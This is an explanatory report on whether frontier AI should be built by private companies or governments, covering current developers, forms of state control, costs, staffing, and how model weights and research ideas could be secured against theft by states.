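# Private or government development of advanced AI, and how officials and developers can share a picture of AI progress

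## Who builds advanced AI today, and what government development would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from writing and programming to analysing images and operating a computer, whereas older AI systems usually did one job. At the end of 2026, a small number of private companies, most of them American, build frontier models. Governments buy, test and regulate these models, but no government is publicly known to have trained one itself.

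Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few oligarchs should not control it. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management or state ownership, and he thinks the United States should reject them for AI too. "Government control" could mean anything from a reporting requirement to a state laboratory, so it helps to know first who does what now.

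### The companies and the governments

Companies build most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of these models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced most of the rest. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. By country, the United States led with 50, followed by China with 30 and South Korea with 5. The list does not include every model, and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier".

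The group at the frontier is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on one common index on 3 December 2026, with 368 points. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other tests rank the top models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. These rankings cover only released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

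Public bodies can train models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that did so on public supercomputers and published everything, including the training data. But the leading models in both rankings above are company products.

Governments mostly use the companies' work. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had withheld that model from general release because of its hacking ability. Governments also test the companies' models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates models that companies submit voluntarily, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

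Governments differ in how they regulate advanced AI. A US executive order of June 2026 rejected any licensing of frontier models and set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access 30 days before release. The European Union, California and New York have passed binding rules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares them. Private and partly private firms also build the leading models in China, but under much tighter state control. The Cairo Review describes "state steering" through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and administrative guidance.

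### How a frontier model comes about

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection between simple processing units, which engineers arrange in layers to form a network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network does its tasks well. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model, so theft is a serious concern, and a government could in principle take possession of a model without taking over any buildings or employees.

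The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. Even at this stage, someone outside the company could have a say in how developers handle, for instance, private information or texts on how to make weapons.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This is the easiest stage for an outsider to detect because it requires so much hardware to run together, and it has an identifiable start. A government that wanted to authorise or forbid frontier training would most naturally do so at this stage.

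After pre-training, the developer refines the model in a stage called post-training. Staff train it further on chosen material and reward good answers, then test it, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but more labour. Since early 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used. An inspector who counted only the chips used in pre-training would therefore miss a good part of what makes a model capable. Someone has to test the model to learn what it can do, and a government body with access can do that alongside the company before release.

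Companies use many models internally before anyone outside sees them. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. The internal version may differ considerably from the public one. Companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let a system read private code or launch new training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds mounting evidence that companies sometimes use models internally for a long time before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that staff appear to have used before the public could, and notes that a company may use a model internally without ever releasing it.

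Outsiders see least of an AI system while it is used only inside the company that built it. At that stage there are no complaints, press coverage or independent research to inform officials without the company's cooperation, so they learn about the system only if the company chooses to tell them or the law requires it to.

A developer decides how to release a model as well as when. It usually combines the model with filters, a chat window and other software, then either keeps the weights and sells access or publishes them for download. The developer can cut off access later, but nobody can recall published weights. After release, the developer collects feedback and keeps updating the model, and outsiders can study it and report accidents.

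In the United States, the company developing a model ordinarily decides when to start and stop training, whether to use the model in-house, and when and how to release it. The exceptions are recent and contested. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over a suspected way around its safeguards, and The Cairo Review concludes that the episode did not settle who has the authority to decide on a release.

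### From regulation to nationalisation

The table lists the main arrangements, roughly in order of state control. Its last two columns cover the decisions that best distinguish a government project from a private one.

| Arrangement | What the state does | Who starts and stops training | Who has the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Sets duties, such as reporting or security | The company | The company |
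| Purchase | Pays to use a model | The company | The company; the state uses it on agreed terms |
| Equity stake | Owns shares | The company | The company |
| Public-private partnership | Divides funding, risks and decisions with companies by contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Consortium | Brings two or more developers into one project | The state | The state, perhaps with the members |
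| Single contractor | Commissions a model from one willing company | The state | The state, perhaps with the company |
| Government laboratory | Trains the model in a laboratory it owns or runs | The state | The state |
| Nationalisation | Takes over a private company or its assets | The state, if it uses its powers as owner | The state |

The US government has less say over the AI it buys than its size as a customer might suggest. Anthropic had already deployed its Claude models in classified settings when it got into a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The company would not allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected to a supplier setting such limits.

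In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies give a US sovereign fund 5% of their equity. A holding of that size would give the public a share of the profits, but it would not on its own give officials the power to halt a training run.

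The lower half of the table follows definitions from *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a paper by Anderson-Samways and Delaney centred on a forecasting workshop. They count any project with two or more developers as a consortium, whether the members are public or private, so the degree of government control could vary a lot within that row. They define a laboratory as governmental if an agency owns most of it or if officials make up most of its management or board, even if a private operator runs it from day to day. They use "nationalisation" more narrowly than the table does, for a project that begins at a private company and ends in a government laboratory. They also treat as a separate category, between contract and takeover, cases in which the government uses a law such as the Defense Production Act to force an unwilling company to do the work.

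A government can also combine several of the milder arrangements, increasing its control through contracts, rules and pressure while the company stays in private hands. This is usually called "soft nationalisation", and The Cairo Review argues that it has already begun in the United States.

### When a project counts as government-led

Anderson-Samways and Delaney count a project as government-led only if the government decides whether and when training starts and stops, and also acquires the final model, so that it can choose how to use it or whether to use it at all. The first condition requires only formal authority over starting and stopping, so officials need not pick the data or the technical settings. The government's copy of the model need not be the only one, but the government must be free to use it as it sees fit, and regulating how the company uses its own copy is not enough.

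They give two hypothetical arrangements that fall short of government development. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run, and the president may stop the run over fears about safety or security. The president never does, and the company finishes the model and puts it to use. The government could have stopped the training but never acquired the model, so this is a private project under close supervision.

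Suppose a law requires any company whose model has certain militarily important features to give the government a copy, but officials have no part in training. This also wouldn't count as government development, because the government had no say in whether anyone should build the model. It could count if the government had both a say in that decision and the power to obtain the model.

The test requires state control of both development and deployment because AI can do harm while a company is developing it as well as after deployment, and a state that controls only one phase leaves the other to someone else. Only a full government project meets this strict test. The NSA's use of Mythos, 30 days of early access and a 5% shareholding all fail it, although together they would change the relation between state and company considerably. The question was designed to have a yes-or-no answer because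 people were being asked for probabilities. The test works well for that purpose but is too coarse to measure government influence.

It also leaves out ownership. A state that owned a company outright but left every decision to the managers would fail the test, while a state that owned nothing could pass it by signing the right contract.

Proposals for a government-led project usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is more powerful than today's products and can be roughly defined as an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Definitions vary, so people who want the state to step in "before AGI" could mean quite different dates. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which examines what would happen if the US government brought development under its direct control, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas.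 The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* distinguishes a weak form, which could take over much of the work people do at a computer, from a strong form that includes superhuman robots capable of assembling a car.

### Who should build, and who knows what

The debate over whether companies or governments should build frontier AI also raises the question of who knows what these systems can do and what they will soon be able to do. Moving the work into government changes who needs that knowledge but doesn't remove the need for it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a "Light-Touch" future, close to the present situation, with a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI itself. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and consider both futures unacceptably dangerous;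 they would prefer an international halt. They ask what governments should be able to see of private development under Light-Touch, and how the people running a National Project would recognise that their own strategy had become too dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers have limited information about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and the least about models in internal use. The developers with the strongest systems also publish the least. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the model size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest models. The people who build and stress-test the most capable models work almost entirely outside government, according to the think tank IFP.

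Kwon and Casper see oversight as circular because it requires information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose. For example, a proposed federal law would let regulators demand a company's code, data and weights, but regulators would first have to know which company to ask. If a system is used only inside the company that built it, they would have no reason to ask any company.

Ignorance of this kind weakens a government in either case. If it leaves development to companies, it has to take their word on whether a model is safe to use or release. If it considers replacing them, it has to judge whether the models have become dangerous enough to justify the disruption, and whether its own people would handle them better. A takeover would not solve the problem. The president in the example above, with a daily report and the power to stop the run, would still need someone on the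 staff who could understand the report and tell when to stop.

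## Money, computing power and staff

Quoted costs for frontier AI range from half a billion dollars to nearly a trillion. The low figures are for one training run, the middle ones for a developer's yearly computing bill, and the highest for everything the large technology companies build in a year. Whether a government could afford a frontier model depends on which of these amounts it would have to match.

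### What a frontier model costs

Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies may have done larger ones since without disclosing them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn operations into dollars with this formula:

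cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Denain and Wu use ranges of utilisation and hourly price for ordinary training. At the cheapest ends of those ranges, 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, a run of Grok 4's size takes about 400 million chip-hours and costs $600 million. At the most expensive ends, 15% and $3, it costs $2.8 billion. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* cites an Epoch AI estimate of $490 million, about 0.05% of annual US defence spending.

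OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for things like smaller experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A government project meant to lead would have to pay for this exploration too, because it would have nobody to copy. A follower could avoid some of that spending, since, as Denain and Wu note, it can learn from publications, rumours and the leading models' own outputs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent only $141 million and $216 million on research computing in a year, so even a small state could probably afford a decent model some way behind the frontier.

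The leaders' computing bills are much larger. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These bills include the cost of serving users, which a government project without a public product could avoid. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. If that share is still the same, matching OpenAI's research would cost roughly $25 billion a year.

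Building a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, costs $38 billion up front, Epoch AI estimates. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of five companies: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, and up to $145 billion at Meta and $88 billion at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The total of $828 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that capital spending at the first four companies was 84% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier.

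Developers have had little trouble raising money so far. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus. On 17 November, Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of $58 billion to $64 billion (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The offering raised about $81 billion two days later, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

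### Comparison with public budgets

People who want a national AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to the Apollo moon programme. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), or about $122 billion in today's economy, and NASA's budget at the height of Apollo at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Both figures imply a GDP of $30.5 trillion ($122 billion ÷ 0.004). The table divides the 2026 sums by that GDP, which slightly overstates their shares because the economy has grown since.

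| Yearly spending | Amount | Share of $30.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at the height of Apollo, scaled to today | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Five technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | $828 billion | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Half of that, for research only | $25 billion | 0.08% |

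Chessen and Martell's *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) puts spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about 0.4% of GDP a year each. Berg and Ho's Apollo figure is higher because it covers all of NASA in its peak year. By either estimate, the five companies are spending several times as large a share of the economy as the government spent on either programme.

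A government would not have to outspend all five, because much of what they build is not for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems and image generation. To match OpenAI, the United States would need to spend $50 billion, or 0.16% of GDP, which is less than half the Manhattan Project's share. It could afford that if Congress were willing. For Britain, whose economy is about an eighth the size, the same amount would be more than 1% of GDP.

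Private funding is also less secure than its size suggests. Four of the five companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and worries about AI spending helped cut the value of technology shares by more than $1 trillion in one day in October. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years. But its customers pay mostly by use, and many have no long-term contract. A state that can borrow for decades would be less exposed to a bad quarter. For now this advantage is hypothetical. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop growth in the near term.

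China spends public money on AI in another way, by investing it in companies through government guidance funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that between 2000 and 2023 these funds put $184 billion, or about $8 billion a year, into Chinese firms that develop AI themselves.

### Staff

Governments find it harder to hire AI researchers than to buy chips. Most professional staff in US federal agencies are on a pay scale that stops a little under $200,000 a year. Agencies can pay more for some hard-to-fill posts, but still far less than AI companies offer. When Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025, its chief executive offered top researchers very large pay packages. AI companies can afford high pay because they earn so much revenue per employee. Epoch AI estimates the figure at about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI.

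Recruitment is also slow. Federal hiring takes around 100 days on average, and a top-secret clearance can add many months. Non-citizens ordinarily cannot get a clearance, which rules out many of the people who develop advanced AI at American companies.

Few new AI specialists go into government. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 62.75% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 31.59% into academia, while government's share stayed below 5% in every year from 2010. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute puts the government share below 1% in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. A frontier project also needs staff who have already managed very large training runs. Few people anywhere have done this, and they are scarcer than new graduates. The economist Sebastien Laye, writing in the Washington Examiner's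 *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), traces nearly all the leading research teams back to Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Even testing models, a much smaller job than building them, stretches the government's resources. Axios reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has an operating budget of $15 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on computing in a little over three hours. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for the work the administration has given it.

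Outside contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and their employees are not civil servants. A government AI laboratory run this way could set its own salaries outside the civil service pay scale, though Congress would still have to agree to fund them and the clearance problem would remain.

### Time

US agencies start drafting a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year it pays for. Suppose an agency had decided in spring 2025 to match the 0.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2024. The money would have arrived in October 2026 at the earliest, and only if Congress had passed the budget on time, which it often fails to do. The agency would then have had to put the contract out to bid, and losing bidders can challenge the result. OpenAI had already reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, before any of that money could have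 arrived.

Private companies build much faster than governments. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would have been impressive for a similar project. Quartz (2026) reports that its successor was meant to reach a gigawatt within 12 months. Developers also release new models every few months, so a specification in a government contract could be out of date before the contract is signed.

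Governments do have an advantage with electricity. Berg and Ho cite earlier work that found power plants above three gigawatts take about five years to build. They argue that federal backing could shorten this considerably, for instance by putting a project's orders ahead of other customers'. Congress can also move quickly in an emergency, though officials would first have to agree that AI was one. Operation Warp Speed, the public-private programme for Covid-19 vaccines that Laye takes as his model, produced results within a year.

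### What public projects have built

The main American effort, the Genesis Mission, is for scientific research. An executive order of November 2025 directed the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. So the laboratories are partners and customers of the frontier developers, and the order does not direct them to build a rival general-purpose model.

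Their computers would not be enough for one anyway. The largest AI machine the department announced in 2025, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, is due to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equivalent in peak speed to about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Solstice is also a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, so the government is relying on private suppliers for more than the chips.

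The European Union plans to build "gigafactories", large computing centres that public and private investors would fund together. The European Commission originally planned to put about 100,000 advanced chips in each. The EU now plans seven, for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The programme would cost about as much as one one-gigawatt data centre, and less than a fifth of what Amazon is spending in 2026. It would help European researchers and start-ups a lot, but Europe would still be behind the leading American companies.

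Switzerland has gone furthest towards a public general-purpose model. A consortium of two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The larger version was trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By a common rule of thumb (6 × weights × tokens), training it took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eightieth of what xAI used for Grok 4, released two months earlier.

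Apertus averaged between 67% and 68% on six tests of general language understanding, according to its developers. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, released more than a year earlier, scored about the same. Meta had trained it on a similar amount of text, so the Swiss team roughly matched it with a similar amount of computing. This is only one comparison, on fairly easy tests, but it suggests that Apertus trails the frontier mostly because it is small, and that a public team can train a model competently.

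### Contracting, pooling and requisition

Those who favour a larger role for the state can reply that the state need not match private spending, because it can use what companies have already built. In the mildest version, the state pays for work the market neglects. Laye wants the government to set goals and tests, fund a few ambitious projects and coordinate computing power. Chessen and Martell want it to support safety research, energy supply and technical approaches that commercial developers ignore. Such a programme avoids most of the staffing problem, since the researchers stay where they are. It also leaves the frontier models in private hands.

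The government could commission its own model from a developer, which would supply the staff and rent the chips. The price might be close to the $25 billion a year given above. Renting enough chips would be the difficult part. About half of the world's AI computing power is outside the top developers, but Epoch AI reports that supply is tight and that rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. A large new government order would push prices up further or leave other customers without chips.

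Berg and Ho consider a more drastic case, in which the government combines private computing power in one project. They assume that it spends $244 billion a year for three years, chip performance per dollar improves by 30% each year, and the project runs the chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation. This gives a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second method, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They settle on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4.

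No such project had begun by December 2026, so that date is no longer realistic. Even without one, private companies' $828 billion is more than three times the annual budget Berg and Ho assumed. A government could still concentrate computing power in one project. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

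Epoch AI's newer figures roughly agree. In H100 equivalents, its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI. The total of 6.13 million is 3.5 times what OpenAI had. OpenAI's computing power was growing fourfold a year, so the company would have reached that total on its own in about 11 months. The estimates are uncertain, especially for DeepMind, which could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Even so, pooling would probably bring a one-time gain of about a year.

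Pooling computing power under the government would also divert much of it from customers, including about a billion people who use OpenAI's products. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter from selling access to its models, and it would lose much of that income if the government diverted its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so the government would have to take it from those companies as well. The government might requisition chips, but researchers who disliked the new arrangement could resign.

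## Security, secrecy and international rivalry

Most people who want a government project argue that the state has to take over AI development for security reasons. They say that advanced AI will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, that a rival state can steal it by copying the weights, and that private companies cannot keep out the best-resourced spies.

The best-known version of this argument is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to make the whole US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. He argues that a lead of a few months could then decide a war, so China would make stealing the model weights its spies' top priority, and no start-up could protect them. Aschenbrenner predicted a government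 project by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The AI companies might merge more or less voluntarily, or work as Pentagon contractors, as Boeing does. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane option.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a formal proposal five months later. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, though the proposed measures are milder than that name suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary would give AI goods a "DX" rating, which puts government orders at the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation does not specify who would start and stop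 training, so the programme might not count as government-led in the strict sense. A year later, the commission's top request was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

Harris and Harris (2025) conclude in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI developer. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists for the report.

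### How decisive the advantage would be

AI already has military uses, as the NSA's work with Mythos shows. A decisive advantage would be much larger, enough for the leader to overpower a rival before the rival caught up. Chessen and Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. They expect AGI to behave like other general-purpose technologies, which most benefit the country that applies them most widely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since published a paper that fits this view. *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models and its manufacturing strength reinforce each other, because cheap models spread quickly through factories, logistics and robotics.

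Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI will speed up AI research. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make a decade's progress in a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. The best downloadable Chinese model now trails the top American one by roughly three months on the index described earlier. At today's pace, stealing a released model would therefore save China little time, though stealing an unreleased one could save a good deal more.

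A rival that steals a model's weights also needs chips to run it. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million AI researchers working at once, and a rival with few chips could run only a fraction of that number. Chessen and Martell think US export controls give America a clear advantage in computing power, though China can make up some of the gap with large numbers of older chips. Stolen weights would probably be most dangerous in tasks that need few copies of the model, such as finding weaknesses in software.

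### How a model could be stolen

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting weights and explains why thieves would want them. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so someone who copied the weights would avoid nearly all the expense. RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to planting a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device. Attackers have already used most of these methods on other targets.

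RAND then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
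| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, protection equal to that for top-secret material | Eight |

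RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. It warned that some of the work could take years. RAND's 32 interviewees agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements for developers to build towards.

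There is better public evidence of spying than of stolen weights. RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked irretrievably. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral, and RAND does not attribute either leak to a foreign state. Harris and Harris cite anonymous company insiders who said foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. But the public cases Harris and Harris list are of other kinds, such as an engineer who took trade secrets from Google and hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. The lack of a public case of a state stealing weights is not very reassuring, though, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

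A rival can also gain a lot without obtaining a model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which requires only access to the product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Better data-centre security would not prevent this. A government project that sold no access would prevent it, but would also give up the customers whose payments now fund frontier development.

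### Security without ownership

RAND's findings support government help with security, which is a smaller step than government development. The state could vet a company's staff, warn it about spies, test its systems by attacking them and guard its data centres, while the company kept deciding what to train. Defence contractors already do classified work under similar conditions. The security measures Aschenbrenner lists are extreme vetting, constant monitoring, secure rooms and physical protection. A law or a contract could impose all of them on a private company, although he says that "security alone is sufficient" to require a government project.

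But companies may not want the help. The stricter measures slow research, and a company that adopted them alone could fall behind. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that OpenAI probably expected only a mild penalty for poor security, whereas falling behind could make it lose the race. He said this was a guess. If he is right, offers of help would achieve little, but a binding standard for every American developer would remove most of the disadvantage of being careful.

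A model that is being sold is also hard to isolate. RAND considers off-the-shelf solutions and standard practice insufficient to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A project without customers could keep all its weights offline, and a company could do the same with a model it decided not to sell. The extra security comes mostly from not serving the public, so a state project would have that advantage only while it had no outside users.

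The government's own record is mixed. RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Harris and Harris want the country to prepare for a national project but warn that it could inherit many of the companies' weaknesses. Key data-centre components come from China and most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. A national project would also have to hire largely from the companies' current staff, so any spies among them might come too.

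### One target or several

Merging the companies' efforts would leave fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and a single perimeter to guard, which could make theft less likely. For example, suppose each of five companies had a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a thief needed only one of the five models, a single project with a 60% chance of being breached, three times that of any one company, would still be slightly safer overall.

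The 67% is probably too high for the risks assumed, because the companies share suppliers and one compromised component could expose several of them at once. A breach of the merged project would also do more damage, since the project would hold all the companies' best ideas, and it would attract better spies. In RAND's scheme, the leading agencies can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. A declared national AGI project would almost certainly be a top-priority target, so it would need SL5, whereas one company among several might have managed with SL4.

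Aschenbrenner would reply that China will soon be spying on the companies as hard as it can anyway. If so, a merger would draw little extra attention, and the smaller perimeter would clearly improve security. But if Chinese interest depends partly on what the US government announces, announcing a merger would make the model weights harder to protect.

### The price of secrecy

Research ideas are harder to protect than weights, which are files that someone can lock away. Staff carry ideas in their heads, and a spy could pick up some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to RAND's work on weights, report that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. A year of new ideas therefore had the same effect as nearly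 tripling the number of chips.

To stop a leading intelligence agency, a developer would have to review its staff's publications, restrict their foreign travel, make them report relationships and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. To stop a top-priority operation, it would also need security-cleared staff, on-site living quarters and strict compartments, with nobody working in more than one of the most sensitive ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this last rule is particularly challenging for AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Their experts broadly agreed that such measures were necessary and very burdensome, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

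No one has measured how much these rules would slow a frontier developer. If, for illustration, they slowed its work on methods by a quarter, that work would yield a 2.2-fold gain in a year instead of a 2.8-fold gain. The developer would still be better off if secrecy kept a rival from copying its ideas, but worse off if the rival would soon have discovered them anyway. Chessen and Martell think this is likely. They describe the worldwide spread of AI knowledge since 2017 as irreversible and expect attempts to restrict it to fail.

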